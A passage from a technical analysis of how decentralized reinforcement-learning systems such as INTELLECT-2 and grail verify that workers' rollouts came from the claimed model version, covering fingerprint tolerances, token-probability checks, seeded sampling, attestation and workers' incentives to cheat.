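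erfanMhi puts the probability of forging the new proof at about 1 in 10^167. That figure fits if the 12,001 accepted values are a share of all the numbers that the sketch format can hold, a little over two billion. But the sketch is still a sum of small products. If the buckets and coefficients kept their earlier ranges, and the description lists no change to them, the largest possible sum is 16 × 15 × 127 = 30,480. The possible values number 60,961, and the validator accepts about a fifth of them.

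The clustering of sketches around zero weakens the check further. Even if every bucket number were 15, the maximum, about 82% of sketches would lie within 6,000 of zero. A miner that sent zero for every position, without running any model for the fingerprint, would then pass all 32 checks about once in 500 attempts. With bucket numbers half that size, which is more realistic, it would pass about four times in five.

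This calculation assumes that the developers made no unlisted changes to the ranges and that the sketch worked as Templar Research first described it. If the calculation is right, the widened tolerance left the hidden-state check almost unable to detect any substitution, so grail's last release relied on the separate comparison of log-probabilities for protection.

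## Whether the check can tell neighbouring versions apart

Suppose a worker generates a rollout with version 39 and labels it 41. The validator loads version 41, and the check catches the worker only if the two versions produce noticeably different fingerprints. No published experiment shows that they do, for either TOPLOC or grail's proof. Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC only on changes far larger than one round of training makes. They call slight gradient updates "significantly harder" to detect and leave detecting them to future research.

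grail's developers claim more. Templar Research describes validators as verifying that every sample came from the correct checkpoint, and Miahi and Belilovsky state that the proof keeps out rollouts from outdated ones. No measurement with a neighbouring version has surfaced to support either statement. The near absence of false alarms and the 148-bit figure would both also hold for a check that accepted any recent checkpoint.

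The missing experiment would take little compute. Someone could generate a few hundred answers with version 39, check them against versions 39, 40 and 41 on another type of GPU, and report how often each check passed. *Training Witnesses* (2026) uses a similar graded design to test a sketch of the weights meant for verifying training. It adds random changes of between 0.00001 and 0.1 to a finished checkpoint and records which ones the sketch detects. But a validator of rollouts never sees the weights in a worker's memory. For rollouts, the available evidence is calculations and some experiments on other small changes.

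### How much room TOPLOC's thresholds leave

TOPLOC allows 38 exponent mismatches, far more than a typical honest worker produces. In one test, Ong and colleagues compared the 128 largest hidden-state values at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers. The exponents differed in 0.5% of the 256,000 comparisons, an average of less than one mismatch per 128 values. A rollout from a neighbouring version could therefore have dozens more mismatches in a typical interval and still pass.

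The mantissa test is stricter, but it still allows an average difference of 10 steps. Each step is 1/128 of the power of two below the value, so 10 steps amount to between 4% and 8% of the value. If version 39's hidden-state values were all 4% larger than version 41's, the average difference would be about 7 steps, and about 7 of the 128 exponents would change. The rollout would pass unless rounding differences added a lot. One or two rounds of INTELLECT-2's training probably moved the hidden states by much less than 4%, although nobody has published the figure.

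Even a much larger change, from BF16 to the 8-bit number format FP8, was detectable only by a small margin in preliminary tests by Ong and colleagues. They expect the distinction to be reliable only when worker and validator use the same hardware configuration and attention kernel. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) write in *DiFR* that TOPLOC's single threshold is unsuccessful at detecting minor deviations such as quantization, whereas Jaghouar and colleagues state that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models. Karvonen's team was promoting a rival method, but unlike Jaghouar's team it published measurements. TOPLOC's fingerprints did reveal 4-bit quantization in those measurements once the researchers averaged over several tokens and set the threshold for each model, so the fingerprints contain more information than the fixed thresholds use.

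BF16 rounding also limits the check. When the worker computed in FP32 and the validator in BF16, at most 14 exponents disagreed and the average mantissa difference was at most 4.4 steps. Two honest BF16 machines can disagree by more than that, so a BF16 validator can't tell whether the worker used FP32. It would also miss a training update whose effect was smaller than BF16's rounding.

### How much the weights change between versions

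The trainer usually keeps its weights in FP32 and rounds them to the nearest BF16 value for publication. BF16 values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are 2^(e−7) apart, so a weight that sits exactly on one has to move by half that spacing, 2^(e−8), before the published number changes. This threshold is |w|/256 for a weight of 2^e and close to |w|/512 for one just below 2^(e+1). Miahi and Belilovsky use |w|/256 as the rule of thumb.

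For example, a weight of 0.01 lies between 2^−7 and 2^−6, where the spacing is 0.000061, so it has to move by about 0.00003. Adam sets the size of each update as follows:

update = learning rate × (average recent gradient / typical size of recent gradients)

The fraction is usually around 1 or less. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the weight would need about ten updates in the same direction to reach its next BF16 value. The fraction can exceed 1 when large gradients follow a long run of small ones. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that it stays below 10 with the default settings of PyTorch, a common training library, and a gradient sequence that they constructed to push it up reached only 6.6. With the settings that grail used, they prove that it stays below about 1.4.

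A single update of typical size can therefore change a weight's BF16 value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.00077 (256 times the learning rate) or is already close to a rounding boundary. Miahi and Belilovsky examined five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In each model, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were larger than 0.00077, and the median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018.

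They then trained the same five models with GRPO on mathematics problems, for 400 updates and with four random seeds. On average, about 99% of the BF16 weights were identical before and after an update, and the share never fell below 98%. Between checkpoints eight updates apart, more than 98% were identical in every model. The share of unchanged weights is higher than the share of large weights because many updates reverse each other and many FP32 weights are near the middle of their rounding interval. Stale rollouts made little difference. When the researchers refreshed the generating policy only every 32 updates, more than 98.5% of the weights still matched from one update to the next.

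INTELLECT-2 made eight updates per version at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. If each update moved a weight by the learning rate, and always in the same direction, the weight would move by

8 × 3 × 10⁻⁷ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶

between versions. That is 0.8 of a single update in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments. The size below which weights are likely to change is 256 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0006. If INTELLECT-2's weights are about as large as those of the five models, then consecutive versions should share about 99% of their BF16 weights. Versions 39 and 41 should still share about 98%.

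### Why a 1% change in the weights can matter

One percent of INTELLECT-2's 32 billion weights is 320 million. Rounding also makes the change look more concentrated than it is. If training increases 100 weights near 0.01 by a hundredth of a BF16 spacing each, and the weights are spread evenly over their rounding intervals, about one of them crosses a boundary and jumps by a full spacing, while the other 99 keep their published value. The total change is about one spacing both before and after rounding, but a comparison of the BF16 files finds 99% of the weights unchanged, although training changed all of them.

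The direction of the changes matters even more. A hidden-state value is essentially a sum of thousands of products of a weight and an input. Suppose there are 4,096 products, each of size 1 with a random sign. They mostly cancel, so the sum is typically about 64. If 1% of the weights change by one BF16 step, about 0.6%, then 41 products change by 0.006 each. If those changes have random signs, they add up to about 0.04, which is 0.06% of the sum. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 0.25, or 0.4%.

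Training updates are closer to the second case than random changes are, because the optimizer computes them to make particular answers more or less probable. Random changes of the kind in *Training Witnesses* therefore can't substitute for a training update of the same size. A shift of 0.4% is about as large as the smallest difference BF16 can represent, and a model of this size has dozens of layers whose changes can add up or partly cancel, so the effect of one version on the final hidden states could be smaller than the rounding differences between honest machines or several times larger. These figures are only an illustration, and a measurement would have to replace them.

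### How sensitive grail's sketch was

Suppose using policy version 39 instead of 41 moves one of a position's 32 values into the next bucket. In the first published version of grail's proof, this shifts the sketch by the value's coefficient. Of the 255 possible coefficients, 101 are within the tolerance of 50, so the position still passes about 40% of the time.

Now suppose that the wrong version causes such a shift at 5% of positions and has no effect at the others. Each checked position fails with probability 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The validator checks 16 positions, and all of them pass with probability 0.97^16, or about 61%. The same calculation for other rates gives:

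| Share of positions with a one-bucket shift | One rollout passes | Ten rollouts all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 91% | 38% |
| 5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 13% | below 0.1% |

The shares in the left-hand column are assumptions, since nobody has published the rate at which rollouts from a neighbouring version fail the check. If the rate were 5%, grail would have caught most miners that kept using old weights, because a single failed rollout led to a ban of about two hours. A miner that used old weights for only one or two rollouts would probably have gone undetected.

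The table applies equally to honest miners, because the sketch changes in the same way whether rounding or a different version moved the value. Templar Research reported essentially no false alarms, so honest shifts must have occurred at well below 0.1% of positions. Otherwise about one honest rollout in a hundred would have failed. Such a low rate is plausible if miners computed their fingerprints with the forward-pass code that grail shared with its validators, even if they had rewritten the program that generated the answers. Because each bucket spans a factor of two, changing every value by just 0.1% would shift the bucket at about 5% of positions. A neighbouring version that changed the hidden states by that much would therefore have been distinguishable from honest rounding, provided that honest machines usually reproduced exactly the same BF16 values.

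In the April 2026 release, if the coefficients kept their range, shifting all 16 values by one bucket would change the sketch by at most 16 × 127 = 2,032, well within the new tolerance of 6,000. A rollout from a neighbouring version could therefore fail the check only if different values were among the 16 largest, or if some of them had moved by several buckets.

### Detecting a single fine-tuning step

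Research on a related problem shows that a very small training update can leave a measurable trace. Companies that sell access to a language model sometimes change it without telling customers, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap test for such changes. The customer sends the one-letter prompt "x" ten times, each time requesting a single token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, then averages each token's log-probability. The customer later repeats the procedure, and the test statistic is the average gap between the old and new figures.

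To judge whether a gap is large, the test pools the 20 responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the real one. If random splits almost never produce such a gap, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning, adding noise or deleting weights. The mildest fine-tuned version had received a single update on one conversation, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and they report that the test could detect even this change. They made the update in BF16, where changes smaller than about |w|/256 disappear, so most weights were probably identical to the original's. This supports the argument that a sparse change in the weights can measurably affect the output.

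Their standard for good detection was an AUC of 0.9, meaning that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one in nine out of ten comparisons. That is useful for monitoring but too weak for banning workers on a single test. If both models' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unchanged models would catch only about 30% of changed ones.

Detection also depended on the kind of update. Every method had trouble detecting updates made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts weight changes to a small number of directions. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step.

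Decentralized training is a harder setting than this experiment. Chauvin and colleagues ran all the models on one type of GPU, so the only unintentional noise came from other requests processed at the same time. Their method flags any systematic difference, including a change of hardware, so a worker whose GPU differs from the validator's could look like a worker with different weights. When they monitored 189 commercial services, they reported a change only if the score rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum, which filtered out small shifts such as those a single training step would cause. They found 37 suspected changes but could confirm none with the companies.

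A validator also has less control over the input than the customer, who chose the prompt and could repeat it. A worker submits each answer only once. A worker might also recognize test prompts and use the right weights only for them, which Chauvin and colleagues discuss as a form of evasion.

### Choosing the nearest version

A validator could compare a rollout with every version in the staleness window and assign it to the one that fits best. Suppose a hidden-state value should be 40 under version 41 and 41 under version 39, and the value in the fingerprint is 40.3. A check with a tolerance of 2 accepts the rollout as coming from either version. The nearest-version test picks version 41, because the fingerprint is 0.3 away from that version's value and 0.7 away from version 39's.

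The comparison also removes part of the hardware noise. If the worker's GPU makes some values slightly too large, the distances to both candidates include the same error, whereas the error counts in full against a fixed tolerance. In Ong and colleagues' results, the largest average mantissa difference for a worker with one RTX 4090 was 4.0 steps when the validator used the same kind of card and 6.3 steps when it used an A100. That gap could easily hide a small difference between versions.

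A nearest-version test could also help honest workers. If a download failed and a worker's software kept running version 40, the validator could correct the label from 41 to 40 instead of banning the worker, and keep the rollout if it was recent enough.

The main drawback of this test is the extra compute. With five candidate versions, the validator needs five prefill passes instead of one, and it has to keep the weights of all five or rebuild them from patches. It could reduce this work by checking only a sample of each worker's rollouts. The test also always selects one of the candidates, even if the worker used some other model, so the validator would still need a threshold to reject rollouts that fit no version well. No published account describes INTELLECT-2 or grail using such a test.

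### Pooling evidence over many tokens

A difference too small to show up in one fingerprint can become clear over thousands. Activation-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, relies on this. The worker multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix that the validator also knows, compressing thousands of values into, say, eight. The validator does the same with its own hidden state, measures the distance between the two results and averages the distances over many tokens. It sets the threshold from trusted runs on several types of hardware, after capping extreme distances so that one outlier can't dominate the average.

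For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, about four tokens were enough to detect that the worker had stored its KV cache in FP8. Qwen3-30B-A3B had noisier honest runs and needed up to 20. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method that uses only the generated tokens and a shared random seed. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect the same change, because the altered system usually generated the same token as the correct one.

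None of the altered configurations in these experiments was a neighbouring training version. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B in a different inference program differed from the reference about as much as runs with the FP8 cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left these honest runs out of the main analysis and discussed them separately. The results also show a limit of pooling, because averaging over more tokens removes random noise but not a difference that is always in the same direction.

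The validator can combine pooling with the comparison between versions, using only the text of the answers. For each token it calculates the probability under both candidates and adds up

log( probability under version 41 / probability under version 39 )

A positive total favours version 41. The evidence accumulates at a rate that depends on the divergence between the versions, which is the average of this logarithm over tokens that version 41 generates. In an earlier example, a token had a probability of 0.25 under version 41 and 0.20 under version 39. If both versions spread the remaining probability over the other tokens in the same proportions, the divergence at that position is 0.0074. If one position in 74 looked like this and the versions agreed everywhere else, the divergence would average 0.0001 per token.

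Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a total of ln 100 = 4.6, so the validator would need 4.6 / 0.0001, or about 46,000 tokens, which is 15 answers of 3,000 tokens. But 4.6 is only the average total at that length. Individual totals vary by about 3 in either direction, so the evidence would favour the wrong version about 6% of the time. Reducing this to one case in a thousand would take about 190,000 tokens, or 64 answers. A worker that supplied 2% of an INTELLECT-2 batch would have submitted about 82 answers per round, so the test would have been feasible for a regular contributor.

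The divergence of 0.0001 is an assumption. If the true divergence between neighbours were a tenth of that, the check would need ten times as many tokens. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the difference between the versions, so if training continued in the same direction, versions twice as far apart would need a quarter of the tokens. Fingerprints could also reduce the number of tokens considerably. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, detecting 4-bit quantization took about 300 tokens using the text alone and two using the hidden states.

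The test on text also assumes that the worker did not choose which of its answers to submit. Training makes correct answers more probable, so if a worker generated answers with version 39 and submitted only the correct ones, they would look more like version 41's answers than they should.

### Making inference reproducible

Another approach is to remove the noise, so that an honest worker and the validator always compute exactly the same bits. The validator could then compare SHA-256 hashes of the hidden states, and any difference would reveal a wrong version. Neighbouring versions differ in 320 million weights, which would almost certainly change at least one bit among the thousands of values in each hidden state.

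Ordinary inference is not exactly reproducible. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, which gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different outputs. The main cause was server load, which determines how many requests the GPU processes together.

He and his colleagues showed that programmers can avoid the problem with kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. VeXact, the generation program in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, uses such kernels, runs the same model code as the trainer, and disables an optimization that splits the stored attention data. The fixed order of operations makes the kernels somewhat slower.

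Karvonen and colleagues point out that exact reproduction works when the model, the software and the type of device are all fixed. The software and devices would be harder to standardize across a pool of strangers' machines than in a single operator's cluster. INTELLECT-2 accepted anything from consumer cards to data-centre GPUs. To use exact checks, Prime Intellect would have had to limit the pool to a few GPU types and run validators on each type. It would also have had to prescribe the inference program, which would have ruled out the custom optimizations that grail was designed to encourage.

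More precise arithmetic would partly solve this. When Ong and colleagues ran both generation and validation in FP32, at most one exponent in 128 disagreed, and the average mantissa difference was at most 180 FP32 steps. One BF16 step equals 65,536 FP32 steps, so the largest average difference between honest runs was about 2,000 times smaller in FP32 than in BF16. A validator could then set much tighter thresholds and would be far more likely to detect a neighbouring version.

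But FP32 weights take up twice as much memory as BF16 weights. INTELLECT-2's 62 GB model would need 124 GB, and the four RTX 3090 cards that were enough to take part have only 96 GB. A worker could store the weights in BF16 and convert them just before each calculation, but the calculations would still be slower.

### Attested hardware

Attestation would let the validator check the version without comparing hidden states. Some server processors and data-centre GPUs can run a program in a protected area of memory and produce a signed report of what they loaded. The signing key is built into the chip and certified by the manufacturer. The protected program could hash the weights in memory, generate the answers, and sign the hash together with the answers and a fresh random number from the validator. The validator would then compare the hash with that of version 41. Changing a single weight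 would change the hash, so neighbouring versions would be as easy to tell apart as different models.

Attestation would make version labels trustworthy on machines that the trainer doesn't control. *AuroraRL* (2026), a system for training over widely separated machines, already gives each update file a version identifier and an integrity hash, so an interrupted transfer leaves no doubt about which version a machine holds. These identifiers show which update arrived, and attestation could connect them to the program that actually generated the answers.

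The signature on the report will still be valid if the program hashes one set of weights and then generates with another, so the trainer would have to inspect the program and accept reports only from approved builds. Miners could no longer rewrite their software, which grail allowed. Consumer graphics cards such as the RTX 3090 don't offer this protection, so many of the machines that INTELLECT-2 was meant to attract could not take part.

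Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. It is usually used by companies that rent machines in someone else's data centre and worry about the operator. In decentralized training, the worker owns the machine, can open it, and may profit from extracting the signing key. Researchers have carried out physical attacks of this kind on protected server processors. With a stolen key, a worker could attest to any policy version, and the validator would again need fingerprints to detect a false claim.

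## Tokens generated by a different model from the one fingerprinted

Comparing fingerprints can show a validator which weights processed a text, but not which weights generated it. A worker can generate the answer with another model and then run version 41 over the finished text, as the validator will do later. The fingerprint passes because the hidden states come from version 41. Karvonen and colleagues call this kind of check a proof of "reconstructability rather than generation authenticity".

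Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this substitution, which they call speculative decoding. The term usually refers to a harmless technique in which a small model drafts tokens and a large model accepts or replaces each one, so the text follows the large model's probabilities. Ong and colleagues are worried about the case where the large model never corrects the draft.

A more sensitive fingerprint would not help. The hashes would match even if inference were reproducible to the last bit, because the worker did run the right weights over the text. Attested hardware would help only if the attestation covered the program that picks the tokens.

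Karvonen and colleagues argue that a worker who cheats by generating tokens with a different model saves little compute, since the worker still has to run the correct model once over the text. But they also say that prefill has three to five times the throughput of generation, so that one pass takes much less compute than writing the answer with the correct model.

### Two abuses on grail's network

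Grail's developers found this gap because miners exploited it. Templar Research reports two kinds of abuse from the early deployment, and the hidden-state sketches passed verification in both.

Some miners had a smaller model write the answers and used the correct model only for the fingerprint. Training on such answers harms the policy even when their rewards are correct. Suppose the policy would solve a task 8 times in 16 and the smaller model solves it 2 times in 16. The group average is then 0.125 instead of 0.5, so a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 0.5. The trainer also reinforces wording that the policy would hardly ever produce. The probability ratios meant to correct for text written by a different model are wrong too, because they are calculated as if a version of the policy had written the text.

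Other miners changed the first few tokens of an answer to include a shortcut or the solution itself. In the divisibility task, such an answer might open by stating that the result is 47. The policy then stops early because the solution is already there, and Templar Research saw answer lengths collapse. The reward is still 1, so training makes the policy more likely to open with a number and skip the counting. When a new task comes without the number, the policy will have learned to guess it. Grail's trainer also preferred groups with more reward per token, which would have favoured these short answers.

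### Checking the probabilities of the chosen tokens

The validator's prefill also gives the probability of every token in the text under the claimed version. Suppose that at some position version 41 gives "6" a probability of 0.98 and "7" a probability of 0.005. An honest worker would write "7" there about once in 200 answers, while a smaller model that gives "7" a probability of 0.2 would write it about once in five. One unlikely token is no evidence of cheating, but an answer with many of them probably came from another model.

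Jaghouar and colleagues look at the distribution of these probabilities across the answer's tokens. They expect a single peak near 1, falling away towards 0, if the fingerprinted model generated the text, and a second peak near 0 if a smaller model did. They give no threshold or error rates.

Templar Research, by contrast, reports that token probabilities in normal text from large models often form two clusters, one of them near zero. It cites INTELLECT-2 for this, but INTELLECT-2 treats that pattern as a sign of cheating. Measurements by Karvonen and colleagues fit the INTELLECT-2 account better. When Qwen3-8B answered ordinary chat prompts, only a tenth of its tokens had a probability below about 0.27, and one in a hundred was below about 0.04 (converted from the published logarithms). The sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens, so the tail of low probabilities would be somewhat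 longer without that restriction.

Grail's validators used the 10th percentile of the probabilities, the value that a tenth of the tokens fall below. With Qwen3-8B's figures, this is 0.27 for an honest rollout. If another model's text had tokens below 0.04 at another 9% of positions, the 10th percentile would drop to about 0.04. In harder cases the validators also used the median. The developers tried other statistics, including skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of a distribution, but most were too noisy or varied too much with the prompt.

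The validators calculated these values over the whole answer and again over its opening. Ten altered tokens make up 1% of a 1,000-token answer and can't change its 10th percentile much. They make up 20% of the first 50 tokens, so the 10th percentile of that window falls sharply if the policy assigns them low probabilities. (Templar Research doesn't publish the window's length, so 50 is only an example.) An altered opening would pass if the policy assigned its tokens high probabilities.

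### End tokens and reported log-probabilities

Long answers take more compute to generate, so a worker has a reason to cut them short. In INTELLECT-2, an answer had to reach the maximum length or finish with the end token, which a model generates when its answer is complete. The validator required that token to have a probability above 0.1. A worker that stopped in the middle of a calculation would normally fail this check, because the policy would give the end token almost no probability there.

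This rule sometimes rejects answers from honest workers. Suppose an answer passes ten points where the policy has a 1% chance of stopping at each. An honest worker stops at one of them about 10% of the time, and the validator rejects the file. Most models stop more predictably than this, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how often honest workers' files were rejected. Grail had a similar rule, which required the end token's probability to be consistent with the model.

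Like the fingerprint, grail's comparison of reported log-probabilities can miss tokens generated by the wrong model. It catches a miner that reports the wrong model's log-probabilities, but not one that recomputes them with the correct weights, as grail's standard software did for every miner in its separate fingerprinting pass. If the widened tolerance of April 2026 did disable the sketch, the log-probabilities could still show that the correct weights had processed the text, but not that they had generated it.

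### Why grail banned at once for one failure and not for the other

In grail, validators immediately banned a miner for a failed sketch, because Templar Research had seen essentially no false alarms from that check. The percentile check occasionally produced false alarms, since the probabilities vary with the prompt and with chance. The validators therefore counted a failure of this check as an anomaly and imposed the same ban only when a significant fraction of a miner's sampled rollouts failed it within one window.

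Suppose honest rollouts fail the percentile check 2% of the time and a validator samples 16 of them per window. If a single failure led to a ban, an honest miner would have a 28% chance of being banned in each window. Requiring four failures lowers that chance to about 1 in 4,000. A miner that generates all its text with a smaller model, and whose rollouts fail 60% of the time, would still reach four failures in 99.9% of windows.

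Because the check is this lenient, it misses occasional cheating. If only a tenth of the miner's rollouts came from the smaller model, about 8% would fail, and the miner would reach four failures in about 3% of windows. These rates are invented, because Templar Research publishes neither the real rates nor the fraction that triggered a ban.

### When the writer is an older version of the same policy

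A worker might generate an answer with version 39 but fingerprint it with version 41, for example if it kept generating while downloading the new weights and computed the fingerprints after they arrived. The fingerprint and the recomputed log-probabilities would then be genuine, so only the percentile check and the end-token rule could detect the mismatch.

Both rely on tokens to which the claimed version assigns very low probability. Version 39 very rarely generates such tokens, because its probabilities are close to the claimed version's. *RollVerify* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured this closeness in a system where interrupted answers continue under the new weights, so many answers contain text from older versions. For every token, it divided the probability under the updated policy by the probability under the version that generated the token, and recorded how far the ratio was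 from 1. The average distance was 0.025 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.017 and 0.016 for two larger ones.

A shift of 2% would move a 10th percentile of 0.27 by about 0.005. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, chance alone moves it by roughly 0.02 in either direction, if the tokens are independent. The shift may be larger for uncertain tokens, but some of them become more likely and others less, so their effects on the percentile largely cancel out. In Karvonen and colleagues' data, quantizing Qwen3-8B to 4 bits, a much coarser change than a round of training, lowered its 10th percentile only from 0.27 to 0.25.

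The end-token rule does no better. An end token with a probability of 0.95 under one version will have about the same probability under the other, and only an end token with a probability very close to 0.1 could pass with version 39 and fail with version 41.

The checks on the text almost certainly fail to detect tokens generated by a neighbouring policy version. They might detect a much older one. grail's model improved so much during its run that an answer from the first checkpoint might be improbable under the last, but no published test exists. Templar Research, grail's developer, was also planning to loosen the check so that it would tolerate a controlled amount of variation from outdated or unusual sampling and penalize only extreme cases.

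A shift too small for these checks to detect can still affect training. When Yao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the mixed answers, it scored 19.5 on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 29.4 when trained only on fresh answers. Discarding every answer with an average shift above 0.005 raised the score to 29.9. INTELLECT-2's small ablation showed no such harm, so the effect depends on the set-up. The filter uses the generating version's probabilities, which strangers' machines could misreport.

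The pooled comparison of two versions described earlier does address the gap, because it uses only the text. An average shift of 2% implies a divergence of at least about 0.0002 per token, which is twice the value assumed in that comparison. Reaching average odds of 100 to 1 would therefore take at most about 23,000 tokens.

### Sampling with a shared seed

With ordinary sampling, the same weights can produce many different answers, so a validator can only judge whether the answer it received is plausible. If the validator also knows the random numbers used for sampling, nearly every token has one correct value. Token-DiFR, the method by Karvonen and colleagues that uses only the generated tokens, relies on the validator knowing these numbers.

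The check relies on how vLLM and many other programs choose tokens. The model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. For each token, the program multiplies random noise by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, and adds the result to the logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. A seed fixes the noise. Suppose the temperature is 1, the logits of "6" and "7" are 2.0 and 1.2, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the program must pick "6" over "7".

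The validator runs one prefill over the submitted answer, regenerates the noise from the seed and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. In the example, if the answer has "7", the validator records 0.2, the difference between the two totals. If the tokens agree, it records zero. It averages the differences and applies a threshold, as in Activation-DiFR. Rounding differences between GPUs can change a choice only where two totals almost tie, so honest runs produce few disagreements, mostly small.

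Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the worker's token was the validator's choice, using about 400,000 to 800,000 tokens per run.

| Worker's run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but split over four GPUs | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| KV cache stored in FP8 | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

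Even the wrong seed gives the right token most of the time, because the model usually puts nearly all the probability on one token. Only a minority of positions therefore provide evidence, and the validator needs a fairly long text. For 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 300 tokens mentioned earlier gave an AUC above 0.999. With wrongly flagged honest batches limited to 1%, the corresponding score was 0.98 and reached 1.0 only at 1,000 tokens. The FP8 cache took 10,000 tokens to reach 1.0 under the same limit. An automatic ban would require a false alarm rate far below 1%, so a single failed batch is better treated like grail's percentile anomalies.

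Nobody has published a test of Token-DiFR on neighbouring training versions, but figures from Yao and colleagues allow an estimate. An average shift of 2% means that about 1% of the probability at a typical position has moved between tokens, because the shift counts both the increases and the matching decreases. Two models that sample with the same noise then choose different tokens at 1% to 2% of positions. For comparison, the FP8 cache adds about two disagreements per 100 tokens to the honest rate, and it took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A few long answers might therefore be enough to detect version 39, provided that honest runs are as consistent as those of the two 8-billion-parameter models. INTELLECT-2's versions may have been closer together than the ones Yao and colleagues compared, in which case the test would need more text.

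A prescribed seed also prevents a worker from generating several answers to a task and submitting the best, since only one of them will match the noise from that seed. The trainer would have to assign the seeds, because a worker that chose its own could try many and submit the best result. Each of the 16 answers in a GRPO group needs its own seed, or they would all be the same.

### What seeded sampling requires of the workers

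The worker and validator must use the same temperature, filters and procedure for turning the seed into noise. Karvonen and colleagues tested a temperature of 1.0 with two common filters. Top-k of 50 keeps only the 50 most likely tokens, and top-p of 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability.

The filters can cause false alarms. When a token is close to the cut-off, rounding may put it inside the filter on the worker's machine but outside it on the validator's, where it then appears impossible. This happened to about one in 2,000 honest tokens from Qwen3-8B, or one or two per 3,000-token answer. A validator therefore can't reject an answer for a single impossible token, although several near the start would be a strong sign of tampering.

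Small changes to the temperature can also go unnoticed. When honest workers used different types of GPU, the averaged score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with 10,000 tokens, though it could when the hardware matched. The plain probability of the tokens did show the change, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several tests side by side. Token probability is weak alone because a dishonest provider could adjust the temperature to offset the effect of quantization. This reduced detection almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

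Some programs, including Hugging Face's, don't add noise to logits. They draw a number between 0 and 1 and select the token whose interval contains it. If "5", "6" and "7" have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, a draw of 0.65 selects "6", whose interval runs from 0.1 to 0.7. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for both methods. It aims to stop a hacked server from smuggling out a model's weights in its answers, which requires knowing how much freedom the server has once the seed is fixed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the paper estimates the information a server could still hide at under 0.5%. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 in 100 for this result, but the introduction gives 1 in 10,000, so the actual rate is unclear. Several people worked on both this study and Token-DiFR, so the two don't confirm each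 other independently.

Decentralized workers could keep most of their own optimizations, because choosing the token takes very little of the computing time. Speculative decoding is the exception because common versions accept, replace or add tokens by different random rules. The worker would have to record which rule produced each token, and the validator would have to run the draft model too. Karvonen and colleagues sketch such a check but haven't tested it.

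Reinforcement learning can't avoid the need for a seed by generating text at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely token. The answers in a group would be nearly identical, leaving nothing to compare.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining Token-DiFR with fingerprints when the stakes are high. Fingerprints need far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR, which uses the sampling seed to check that the text came from the claimed sampling process. Neither INTELLECT-2 nor grail is known to have used seeded sampling. Token-DiFR appeared in November 2025, six months after the INTELLECT-2 report.

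Cryptographic proofs can also cover the sampling. In *Sable* (2026), the worker proves a statement containing a SHA-256 commitment to the weights, the decoding settings, the prompt, the generated tokens and a random number from the client. The proof covers one forward pass and the sampling decision for every generated token. For a 100-token task and a 3,000-token answer, the forward pass covers 3,099 positions, because the last token is never fed to the model. Such a proof would distinguish version 39 from 41 whichever model the worker had used for drafting, but it requires exactly reproducible inference. The main obstacle for earlier proofs of this kind has been the amount of computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

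## What a worker gains by using an old or substituted version

grail paid miners for valid rollouts, so a wrong answer earned as much as a right one if the miner had generated it properly. Jaghouar and colleagues likewise describe rewards for batches that pass the checks and penalties for those that fail, without giving amounts. Stale answers therefore harm the trainer and cost the worker nothing, while the worker keeps whatever it saves by using old weights.

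### Skipping the download

An average INTELLECT-2 worker could save little waiting time by using an old version, because each new version arrived just as the counter began to require rollouts from it. Skipping versions mainly saves download traffic, which at 62 GB every 22 minutes is about 4 TB a day.

Workers with slower connections had more to gain. A worker that needs 20 minutes to download each version, and waits for it, can generate for only 16 of every 22 minutes. If it kept an old version, it could generate for all 22 and produce 38% more. Below about 375 Mb/s, a worker can't finish downloading one version before the next comes out. On a 100 Mb/s home connection, the download takes 83 minutes, or nearly four training rounds. Someone with four RTX 3090 cards and that connection has enough hardware to take part, but can earn only by using old weights.

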